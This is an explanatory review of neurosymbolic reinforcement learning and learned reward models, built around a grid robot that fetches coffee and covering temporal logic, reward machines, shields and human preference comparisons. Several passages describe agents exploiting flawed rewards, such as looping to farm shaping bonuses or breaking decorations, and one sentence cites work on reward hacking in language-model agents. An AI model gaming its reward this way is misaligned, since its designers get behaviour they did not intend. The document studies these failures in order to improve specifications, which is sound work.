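# Neurosymbolic reinforcement learning and reward models from human feedback as ways to specify agent behaviour

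## Two ways to tell a learning agent what to do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines*, someone has to program the reward, even for a robot that works in the real world. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward, whether or not the designer intended it.

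In simple games, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, designers need a better way to specify what the agent should do, and two families of methods provide one. In neurosymbolic reinforcement learning, a person writes explicit symbols, such as logic formulas, automata or safety rules, and combines them with a neural network that learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of behaviour, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores.

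### States, actions and returns

Both families model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions (what it can do), probabilities for the next state after each action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

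A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. When the agent follows its policy it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions of one run, and each trajectory earns a return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The reward for the first step is r₁, the reward for the second is r₂, and so on. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.73 to the return, while the same reward on the tenth step adds 0.39. Because chance may affect both the environment and the policy, the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. It can keep a table with a value for every state and action if the problem is small, but in a large problem a neural network replaces the table.

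### A robot that must fetch coffee

Toro Icarte and colleagues explain their method with an office drawn as a grid. A robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. One cell holds a coffee machine, another is the office where someone wants the coffee, and several hold decorations that break if the robot steps on them. The robot must bring coffee from the machine to the office without ever stepping on a decoration.

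If the state is only the robot's position and the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, the robot will learn to go straight there without any coffee. No other reward based only on position fixes this. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a run of four moves on this grid that deserves a reward of 1: left onto the coffee machine, right again, then two cells down into the office. A robot that walks down the same two cells without visiting the machine ends in the same place but deserves no reward. The right reward depends on history, so it is non-Markovian when the state is only a position. The usual remedy is to add to the state whether the robot has been to the machine.

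The designer can give the robot a reward of 1 for arriving with coffee, but this reward includes no penalty for breaking decorations. Say the shortest route takes four steps and crosses a decoration on the second, while a clean route takes six. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.73 for the short route and 0.59 for the clean one, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the decoration. Omissions like this are a standard example in the field. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer leaves lava out of a robot's reward because she never considers that the robot might meet any.

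A fine of 0.2 for each broken decoration cuts the return of the short route to 0.55, so the robot goes round. But if somebody moves the furniture so that the clean route takes eight steps, its return falls to 0.48 and the robot goes back to breaking decorations. A much larger fine would fix this case but not every case, because the designer cares whether the robot ever breaks something, while discounted fines measure how often it does. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a choice between two routes. In an office version of the example, one route certainly crosses a single decoration before it reaches the goal. The other is clean unless the robot slips, with probability p, into a spot where it stays for ever and incurs the fine at every step. A designer who wants the best chance of a clean delivery prefers the slippery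 route for any p below 1. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal, any fine above 0.16 makes the robot choose that route when p is 0.1, but no fine does when p is 0.3. The expected fine on the slippery route is then one and a half times the fine for the single crossing, so a higher fine only makes the slippery route look worse.

Designers may also be tempted to add rewards that speed up learning. A robot that wanders at random may almost never complete the delivery, and until it does it has nothing to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains that a reward given only for completion can match the designer's intent but be too sparse for efficient learning, while a reward with extra hints is easier to optimise but may lead away from the intent. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example without discounting.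 The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which they rewarded for driving towards a goal but did not punish for driving away. It drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

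Ng, Harada and Russell proved that designers can add hints without changing which policies are best if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score for how promising a state is. A step back then takes away the bonus for the step forward. Such hints cannot fix an original reward that leaves out the decorations. Designers don't always use this form. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications on learning to drive and found hints about how to drive mixed into the reward in 13 of them. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

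### Writing the rule or judging the robot

A rule-writer starts by naming the propositions that matter, that is, statements that are true or false at each step: *coffee* (the robot is at the machine), *office* and *decoration*. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, joins such propositions with operators for time, among them "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). The task becomes

◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬decoration

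or, in words: eventually coffee, and from there eventually the office; and always no decoration. Anyone who writes this down has to settle a point that the English instruction leaves vague. Under "always", a robot that delivers the coffee and afterwards tramples a vase has failed. Littman and colleagues write a similar task as ¬b U g, "avoid b until g", and under that formula the ban ends on delivery. Either way there is no fine to tune. A run satisfies the formula or it does not, and the agent's goal is to make satisfaction as probable as possible. In the case of the slippery route this gives the intended choice for every p below 1.

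Software can translate such a formula into a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through the task and gives the reward, or into a shield, which blocks actions that would break a safety rule. Both depend on a labelling function, which uses raw observations to determine which propositions are true. In the grid, it only has to look up the robot's position. A physical robot would need cameras and a trained classifier, and the classifier's errors would cause the rule to be misapplied.

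This approach has roots in symbolic AI and formal verification. Symbolic AI is the rule-based tradition that *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) dates from the 1950s to the 1980s. Formal verification is the mathematical checking of computer programs, and Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for that purpose in 1977. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove applied temporal logic to rewards in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They assigned values to formulas about whole courses of behaviour and gave an algorithm that converts the result into an ordinary MDP. Robots and deep learning came later. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), for instance, describes a robot that learned to place toast from a reward derived from a formula.

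A person giving feedback judges the agent's behaviour instead of writing a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The team fitted a neural network reward function to the answers while the agent trained on the network's current scores. Someone teaching the coffee robot this way would choose a clip of it stepping round a vase over one of it walking across the vase. The teacher has to recognise good behaviour but need not define or demonstrate it. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward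 by hand.

Human feedback does not solve the problem of history. Like a hand-written reward, a reward model that scores each moment from the robot's position alone cannot distinguish a delivery from an empty-handed visit. Christiano and colleagues note that when observations are incomplete, the learned reward may have to depend on the whole sequence. A human judge watching a two-second clip also cannot tell whether the robot is making a delivery unless the cup is visible. If no clip contains a decoration, the judge's answers carry no information about decorations.

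The statistics behind these comparisons come from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and they resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. Around 2012, Wilson's and Akrour's groups used comparisons of trajectories to train agents on fairly small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled this approach up, and developers later used it to make chatbots' answers more helpful, honest and harmless. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in its reward, which developers learn from people's preferences instead of taking it as fixed by the environment.

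### Specification, robustness and scalability

A specification succeeds when the stated objective matches what the designer meant. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made this measurable in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments. In each one, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step. If it takes the short route, it pushes a box to a place from which it cannot move it back, and only the hidden score deducts 5 or 10 points for that. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts these environments to agents built on language models.

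Specifying behaviour with symbolic rules requires defining both the formula and the meaning of its symbols. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its neural part may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops in both cases. The car's decisions are still correct, but reusing the labels in an emergency vehicle can cause wrong decisions, because that vehicle may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

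The emergency vehicle also illustrates robustness, meaning whether an objective that works in training keeps working under optimisation, noise and new conditions. Leike and colleagues use the word only for problems where the visible and hidden scores are identical and the agent still does badly, and they class exploiting errors in a reward as a specification problem. The line between robustness and specification problems is blurred, because a reward may rank all ordinary behaviour correctly, and its flaw may appear only after long training has found unusual behaviour that it ranks too high.

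Noise comes from sensors when learning reward machines and from human judges in preference learning. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection of events, which real sensors seldom achieve, and that detection errors lead to incorrect machines. How much harm an error does depends on the task. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022), a sensor reports coffee where there is water, which is harmless because the task accepts either drink but would not be harmless for the coffee robot. For preference learning, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the right answer is.

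Scalability concerns how much labour, data and computing larger tasks require. Rule-writers must define a way to measure everything their rules mention. For driving, Knox and colleagues list what a reward might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A shield also needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges as the main drawback. Rules can also require a lot of computing, because the circuits that some neurosymbolic systems compile from them may grow exponentially, according to Marra and colleagues. However, rules are reusable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) give the example of an agent that has learned to deliver coffee and mail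 and must now deliver coffee or mail. A formal description lets it recombine the parts it already knows. Feedback takes hours of human attention, and a new task generally requires new judgements.

### Strict and wide senses of "neurosymbolic"

Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, define neurosymbolic AI as a family of methods that combine symbolic and neural techniques to learn from data and reason logically, and add that the field has no universally accepted taxonomy. In the strict sense, neurosymbolic reinforcement learning couples a neural learner to formal symbols that have fixed meanings and fixed rules for combining them, as in reward machines and shields. The wide sense covers any training signal based on explicit criteria. It includes programmatic verifiers, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line and rewards a language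 model if the proof holds; Marra and colleagues count proof checkers among the symbolic tools that already supply supervision for training. It also includes rules in ordinary prose that one language model uses to grade another's output.

Results for one of these methods do not automatically hold for the others. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A shield enforces it, so the robot does not step on a decoration as long as the shield's model of the office and its labels are right. A proof checker is just as exact about each proof it checks, but using it as a source of reward only encourages correct proofs, and the trained model can still produce a false one. An experiment in which shielded agents never break a rule is therefore no evidence that a language model trained with a verifier will obey one. Similarly, faulty sensors can ruin a reward machine on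 a robot, but that is no evidence against proof checkers, which read exact text and have no sensors.

Prose rules graded by a language model are even further from the strict sense. "Break nothing in the office" has no formal meaning to compute, so a neural network judges whether the agent complied, and its mistakes are likely to resemble those of a reward model more than those of an automaton. They also depend on what the grader can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's own scores on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but only weakly on humanoid robots (0.26), where success depended on quantities such as forward velocity that are hard to judge by eye. These figures are rough because there were only two raters. The researchers expect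 AI judges that work from video to have the same trouble. A grader would face a similar problem with the coffee robot if the footage did not show whether there was coffee in the cup.

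## How symbolic rules are turned into rewards and limits on action

To train the coffee robot on its LTL formula, the designer uses software to translate the formula into an automaton, and the robot learns in the environment and the automaton combined. The designer can also remove the ban on decorations from the reward and enforce it by filtering the robot's actions.

### Propositions and labels

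The labelling function L takes the outcome of each step and returns the set of propositions that are true there. On the grid, it returns {coffee} at the machine, {office} at the office, {decoration} on any decoration and the empty set ∅ everywhere else. Applying L to each step turns a trajectory into a trace, which is a sequence of these sets. The earlier run of four moves (left onto the machine, right, down, and down into the office) has the trace {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}.

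Everything that follows uses only the trace. If the robot spills the coffee and no proposition covers spilling, the trace and the reward are the same as for a full cup. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that someone has to write the labelling function by hand for every environment. It has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for the current one, so whoever writes it must either keep extending it or try to foresee every task at the start. Even a simple reward for reaching one particular cell requires a labelling function that marks that cell.

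### The formula

LTL has a small grammar, which Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, write as

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

Here ⊤ means "true", p is any proposition, ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", X is "next" and U is "until". Each formula is true or false at each step of a trace:

- p is true at step t if p belongs to the set at step t.
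- X φ is true at step t if φ is true at step t + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step t if ψ is true at t or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until then.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" (◇φ) stands for ⊤ U φ, and "always φ" (□φ) stands for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

The coffee formula was ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬decoration. On the trace above, *coffee* is true at step 1 and *office* at step 4, so *coffee* and ◇office both hold at step 1 and the first half of the formula is true. The second half is also true, because no set contains *decoration*. If the robot had gone to the office before the coffee machine, the first half would be false, because no visit to the office would follow the coffee.

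LTL in its original form describes infinite traces. A finite run therefore cannot confirm □¬decoration, because the robot might still break something later. Because training episodes end, many researchers use LTLf, a variant that evaluates the same operators on finite traces. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Do It for HER* as the usual choice for specifying rewards in logic. Under LTLf, the robot has obeyed the ban if it has broken nothing by the end of the episode.

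### From the formula to an automaton with memory

Each state of the automaton can be read as the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. At the start, this is the whole formula. After the robot collects the coffee, ◇office ∧ □¬decoration remains, and after the delivery, only □¬decoration. Once a decoration breaks, nothing the robot does can make the formula true. The coffee automaton therefore has four states: no coffee yet, coffee collected, delivered and failed. A run satisfies the formula if it ends in "delivered", the accepting state.

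Tasks without an end, such as patrolling, need a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Jackermeier and colleagues give the example of an agent that must either eventually reach a red area or eventually stay in a green area forever. The automaton for this task begins with two branches, and the agent chooses between them by a jump that takes no time in the environment.

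The agent trains on the product of the environment and the automaton, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, the labelling function determines which propositions are true, and the automaton moves to the corresponding state q′. In Krug and Neider's version of the office, the grid has 15 × 11 = 165 positions. If every episode ends with a delivery or a breakage, the robot has to act in only two automaton states, so it must choose a move in 2 × 165 = 330 pairs.

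In the product, the cell just above the office becomes two states, (cell, no coffee yet) and (cell, coffee collected), and each has one correct reward for the step down. The reward no longer depends on earlier history, so it is Markovian and standard learning algorithms work without change. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task.

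An automaton has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. With four states, it can distinguish between zero, one, two, and three or more broken vases, but it cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the robot has visited a cell.

### The reward machine for coffee

An automaton that accepts or rejects runs can provide rewards if each of its transitions is assigned a number. The simplest scheme, which *Skill Machines* (2022) uses, assigns 1 to transitions into an accepting state and 0 to all others. It works for LTLf and for ordinary LTL formulas that a finite run can confirm or refute.

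Designers can also write the reward machine directly and choose any rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes LTL, which declares what should happen, from reward machines, which give a procedure for rewarding the agent. Reward machines can express everything that LTLf and regular expressions can, according to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), but unlike full LTL, they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences.

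Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set of propositions P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. The function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state. The function δᵣ returns a numerical reward in a "simple" machine and a reward function in the general form. For example, a general machine could penalize energy use by one formula before the robot has the coffee and by another afterwards.

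The coffee machine has two ordinary states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee collected):

| Machine state | True after the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The machine starts the run of four moves in u₀. The step left makes *coffee* true, so the machine moves to u₁ and the reward is 0. The step right and the first step down make nothing true, so the machine stays in u₁ and both rewards are 0. The last step makes *office* true and ends the episode with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, the machine is still in u₀ and the episode continues, so the robot can go back for the coffee.

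The episode ends on delivery, so this machine needs no rule about breaking decorations afterwards. Breaking one before delivery carries no penalty, but the robot loses its chance of earning the reward of 1.

### One step, several lessons

Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. An ordinary learner records that this step earned nothing without coffee. But the designer's table also shows that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step from s to s′, the program looks up the next machine state and the reward for every machine state u, and passes all of these experiences to the learner. The robot thus learns how to reach the office with coffee before it has ever found any.

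The invented experiences are accurate because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves through the building. They would be wrong if carrying a cup made the robot slower and the environment's own state did not record the cup. CRM also requires an "off-policy" algorithm, one that can learn from experience its current policy did not produce. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. CRM makes this update once for every machine state.

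The same researchers use the machine's structure in two more ways. They treat the machine as a small MDP, calculate a value for each of its states, and derive hints of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from these values. They also train a separate small policy for each transition, such as "get from u₀ to u₁", and another policy to choose among them. These separate policies can be short-sighted. If the building has two coffee machines, a policy trained only to get coffee as soon as possible goes to the nearer one, even when using the farther one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

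### How a shield works

A shield can enforce only part of the coffee formula. The rule against breaking decorations, □¬decoration, is a safety property, which means that any violation happens within finitely many steps and cannot be undone by later actions. "Eventually fetch coffee" is not a safety property, because a robot that has stood idle for an hour may still fetch the coffee. The shield therefore enforces □¬decoration, and the reward is used to encourage delivery.

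Besides the rule, the designer supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. The abstraction must be conservative, so anything that can happen in reality must also be possible in the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre always flows out per second. To reduce wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The agent learns to save heating energy, while the shield only has to enforce the valve rule and keep the water level within its limits.

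Software combines the rule's automaton with the abstraction into a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses what happens within the limits of the model. The game for the tank has 602 states. The algorithm starts with all states in which the rule still holds. It removes every state from which the environment can cause a violation whatever the system does, and repeats this step because removing some states may make others unsafe. The remaining states form the winning region. In this region, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside it.

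For the tank, one result is a ban on opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is safe in itself, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and 6 more litres with no outflow would fill the tank to the brim. Similarly, if the coffee robot sometimes slides one cell too far on a polished floor, the shield must forbid any move that would end just short of a vase. If a burst pipe let in 3 litres per second, which the abstraction rules out, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

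At run time, the shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a replaced one. Punishing the unsafe choice does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Giving the unsafe choice the reward its replacement earned leaves the agent with no reason to avoid it. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

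A ban on every action with any risk may leave a robot with nothing to do. Later shields therefore work with probabilities, as in the software that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present. They define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold. In their sample program the threshold is 5% and the calculation looks 15 steps ahead. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. The user provides the model, the safety property, the threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The software builds the model automatically for a family of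 grid worlds, but for any other environment the user has to write it, which can take considerable effort.

A 5% threshold on each action can allow a much higher risk over a whole run, because the formula assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action, when it may take another risk at the next step. Ten independent risks of 5% give about a 40% chance of a violation. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by dividing a total risk budget ε equally among the T steps of a run, so that each step gets ε/T. It also trains a second policy only for safety, which takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action that exceeds the step's allowance. If the designer supplies exact probabilities for the environment, the limit holds from the first training step. Two other versions estimate the dynamics, or the risk itself, from experience, so their protection depends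 on how accurate those estimates have become.

### A rule as a reward and a rule as a block

The coffee machine gives no reward to a robot that breaks a decoration, but risking a break can still raise the robot's expected return. Suppose a four-step route carries a 10% chance of slipping onto a decoration, while a safe route takes six steps. With γ = 0.9, the risky route has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 and the safe one has 0.59. A well-trained robot therefore takes the risky route and breaks a decoration in one run out of ten. A shield set at 5% blocks the step that may cause the slip, so the robot would take the safe route even if the coffee were worth a thousand points.

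Discounting causes this trade, because it makes saving two steps worth some risk. *Skill Machines* avoids the conflict by assuming a deterministic environment. Harsher penalties give the agent a stronger reason to avoid violations but do not prevent them. For example, *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a fixed reward of zero or less at every remaining step once a safety formula is violated, so the agent cannot win back a good return. Another common method maximises reward subject to a cap on the expected cost of violations. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this cap holds only on average, so many runs without violations can offset a disastrous one.

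A block has the opposite weakness, since it gives the agent no goal. A robot that never leaves its charging point breaks no decorations and so complies with the shield. The block also applies when the designer would have wanted an exception, for instance if a vase stands between the robot and a fire extinguisher. For the coffee task, it makes sense to use a reward machine for the delivery and a shield for the ban. The designer then has to decide which requirements to enforce without exception.

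### Deadlines

An ordinary reward machine has no clock, so a rule such as "deliver the coffee within 30 seconds" is awkward to express. The designer could count steps by giving the machine a separate copy of its states for each step, but a 30-step limit would make the machine about thirty times as large, and the count would track time correctly only if all steps lasted equally long.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. A transition can require a clock to read at most 14, for example, and can reset clocks to zero. The agent also chooses how long to wait before each action. In the paper's taxi example, the machine sets a deadline for picking up the passenger and gives a higher reward if the taxi drives slowly, as it should in heavy traffic. The product state includes the clock readings along with the environment state and the machine state, so the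 reward is Markovian again.

A smaller example shows how timing affects the return. In two runs, an agent makes the same three moves, earning 5 for the first and 10 for the last, and waits a total of three time units. It spends one of those units in a state where the penalty for waiting is 1 in the first run and 4 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 6.4 and 5.1. The designer supplies the clocks, the time limits and the waiting penalty for each machine state. A pure deadline needs no waiting penalty, but anyone who adds one is again choosing numbers that the agent can trade against the rest of the reward.

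### Continuous signals

A physical robot measures distances, speeds and angles, but a true-or-false proposition discards most of that information. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities over these measurements and attaches time intervals to the operators. The formula □[0,60](distance > 0.5) requires the coffee robot to stay more than half a metre from the nearest decoration for the first minute.

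STL also defines robustness, a score for how much a run satisfies a formula. For an inequality f > b, the score is f − b. For "and" it is the lower of the two scores, and for "always" it is the lowest score in the interval. If the robot's closest approach to a decoration is 0.7 metres, the robustness is 0.2; if it is 0.3 metres, the robustness is −0.2.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give two reasons not to use this score as the reward. First, the score depends on history, since the robot's current position does not show its closest approach so far, and adding all past positions to the state becomes unmanageable in long tasks. Second, the policy with the highest average score may not be the one that obeys the rule most often. For example, a policy that has 2 metres to spare in three runs out of ten and breaks the rule by 10 centimetres in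 the other seven has an average robustness of 0.53. A policy that always has 20 centimetres to spare averages only 0.2, even though it never breaks the rule.

Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the formula into a timed automaton and give the agent the automaton's current locations and clock readings as memory. The rewards come from the automaton's acceptance condition, and a policy whose total reward reaches the maximum of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The designer writes the inequalities and time intervals, and can set how much random disturbance in the measurements the policy should withstand.

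Automatic translation tends to produce large automata in which the original task is hard to recognise. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) therefore write a small reward machine by hand and use short STL formulas only as the events that move it between states. A formula can also describe an agent that is stuck, so that the machine ends the episode and saves training time. Their framework can run several machines in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards. The weights are again difficult to choose, and a large reward from one machine can make up for failure in another.

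Adalat and Belardinelli add degrees of truth to LTLf itself, mainly to avoid rewards that arrive only on completion. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor tracks the highest value so far for "eventually" and the lowest for "always". A robot that approaches the coffee machine can then earn some reward before it arrives. The labelling function has to return sensible degrees, and its designer must take care that standing near the machine does not earn almost as much reward as reaching it.

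### Conditions on objects and raw states

Propositions multiply when a task involves many objects. Olivieri and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must be close to an object, check that it is item H123 and check that it weighs less than 10. With ordinary LTLf, someone has to write one piece of code that measures the distance and another that looks up the item in the inventory, and the next task may need new code. Their extension puts the condition into the formula itself:

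(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

A general-purpose solver evaluates it at each step. For a different item, the designer changes only the program's constants. The designer still has to provide a state that contains positions, identifiers and weights. The designer also has to use only a restricted part of the logic, because some features of the full language make it impossible to decide automatically whether a formula can be satisfied.

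*FORM* (2025) uses first-order logic in reward machines so that transitions can depend on a whole set of objects. A reward machine for a building with forty decorations would not need a separate proposition and rule for each one. *FORM* focuses on learning these machines from example runs, which quickly becomes infeasible with ordinary reward machines as the number of states and propositions grows. Krug and Neider point out that a labelling function is still necessary.

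Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machine doesn't need a labelling function. Its transitions carry formulas over the raw state, so the coffee machine's cell could be written as 3 ≤ x < 4 ∧ 7 ≤ y < 8. This works well when the state consists of quantities that a person can reason about. If the state is a camera image, nobody can write "the robot holds coffee" as an inequality over pixels, so a trained classifier still has to do the labelling. Krug and Neider also give an algorithm that infers the machine during training. It starts with a one-state machine and revises it whenever the predicted reward differs from the one the environment gave. This speeds up learning when a reward already exists, but it doesn't help a designer who hasn't yet decided what to reward.

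### Changing the rules without retraining

Most of these methods train the agent for one fixed rule. Jackermeier and colleagues train a single policy that takes the task as an input and can follow formulas it was not trained on. For a new formula, their software builds the automaton, searches it for routes to acceptance and writes each route as a list of pairs, each with a condition to bring about and a condition to avoid in the meantime. For the coffee task, the list is (*coffee*, *decoration*), (*office*, *decoration*). The software keeps the conditions as short as possible, which helps the policy to generalise. For example, if any of the sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} would satisfy a condition, the software writes it as a ∧ ¬c.

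The policy receives the whole remaining list because the best way to complete one step may depend on the next. For example, a robot that can get coffee in either of two rooms should avoid the one whose door locks behind it if its next step is elsewhere. Such policies can be given long instructions. One of the test formulas in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) is ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), which means reach b while avoiding a, then d while avoiding c, then f while avoiding e. The designer has to fix the propositions before training, so a new rule can't refer to visitors unless there is already a proposition for them. Nothing enforces a new formula, so how well the agent obeys it depends on how well it has learned to.

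For safety rules, designers can change the shield without changing the policy. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it explores. Twenty possible obstacles give more than a million combinations, far too many to prepare a shield for each. Their method computes one shield per obstacle in advance and combines the relevant ones at runtime. The combined shield allows an action only if each of those shields allows it. That can leave some states with no allowed action, so the algorithm removes those states, then repeatedly removes any state that can no longer avoid the removed ones.

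Preparation took a few minutes in their experiments. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. A few seconds may be acceptable for a slow robot but would be too long for a car. A new rule may also arrive too late to obey, for example when the robot is already moving fast towards an obstacle it has only just detected. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the robot's view as unsafe. The designer must supply a model of the robot's motion and a complete list of the individual rules that might ever apply.

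Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) make the broadest proposal in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, a position paper without experiments. They would store an agent's requirements in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and relations that people can read and edit. The graph has three parts: rules about when an action is applicable, hard constraints and soft preferences. A hard constraint removes actions from the agent's options, as a shield does, so an edit such as "tool X now requires a supervisor's approval" takes effect at the next step. A preference such as "avoid noisy actions at night" becomes a penalty c, and the agent's reward becomes r − λc, where λ sets how much the preference counts.

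Editing a constraint saves more retraining than editing a preference. A trained policy does not change when its reward function does, so the agent may need some further training after a preference is edited before its behaviour settles. The agent can also shift its choice among the allowed actions at run time, but that is a rougher correction. An edited constraint works without further training, though the agent may perform badly if the ban pushes it into situations it has rarely practised. The proposal checks each action against the constraints one step at a time, so where danger builds up over several steps, as in the water tank, someone would still have to compute a shield that plans ahead.

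Khandelwal and colleagues see the link between symbols and observations as a central risk. For example, an office manager might add the rule "do not lift fragile items" in a minute, but the rule has no effect if the robot's labelling function can't detect fragile items. If the function labels steel boxes as glass, the robot stops lifting them.

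## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model learned from human comparisons can help when a designer cannot write the rule, or when the robot cannot reliably detect what the rule mentions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this approach lets people refine the objective while the agent learns, instead of fixing it in advance.

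In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent trains, a person compares clips of its behaviour, and software fits the reward model to those comparisons, all at the same time. Software cuts the pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories, and the person can choose one clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The reward model's new scores guide the agent's next trajectories, which supply the next clips.

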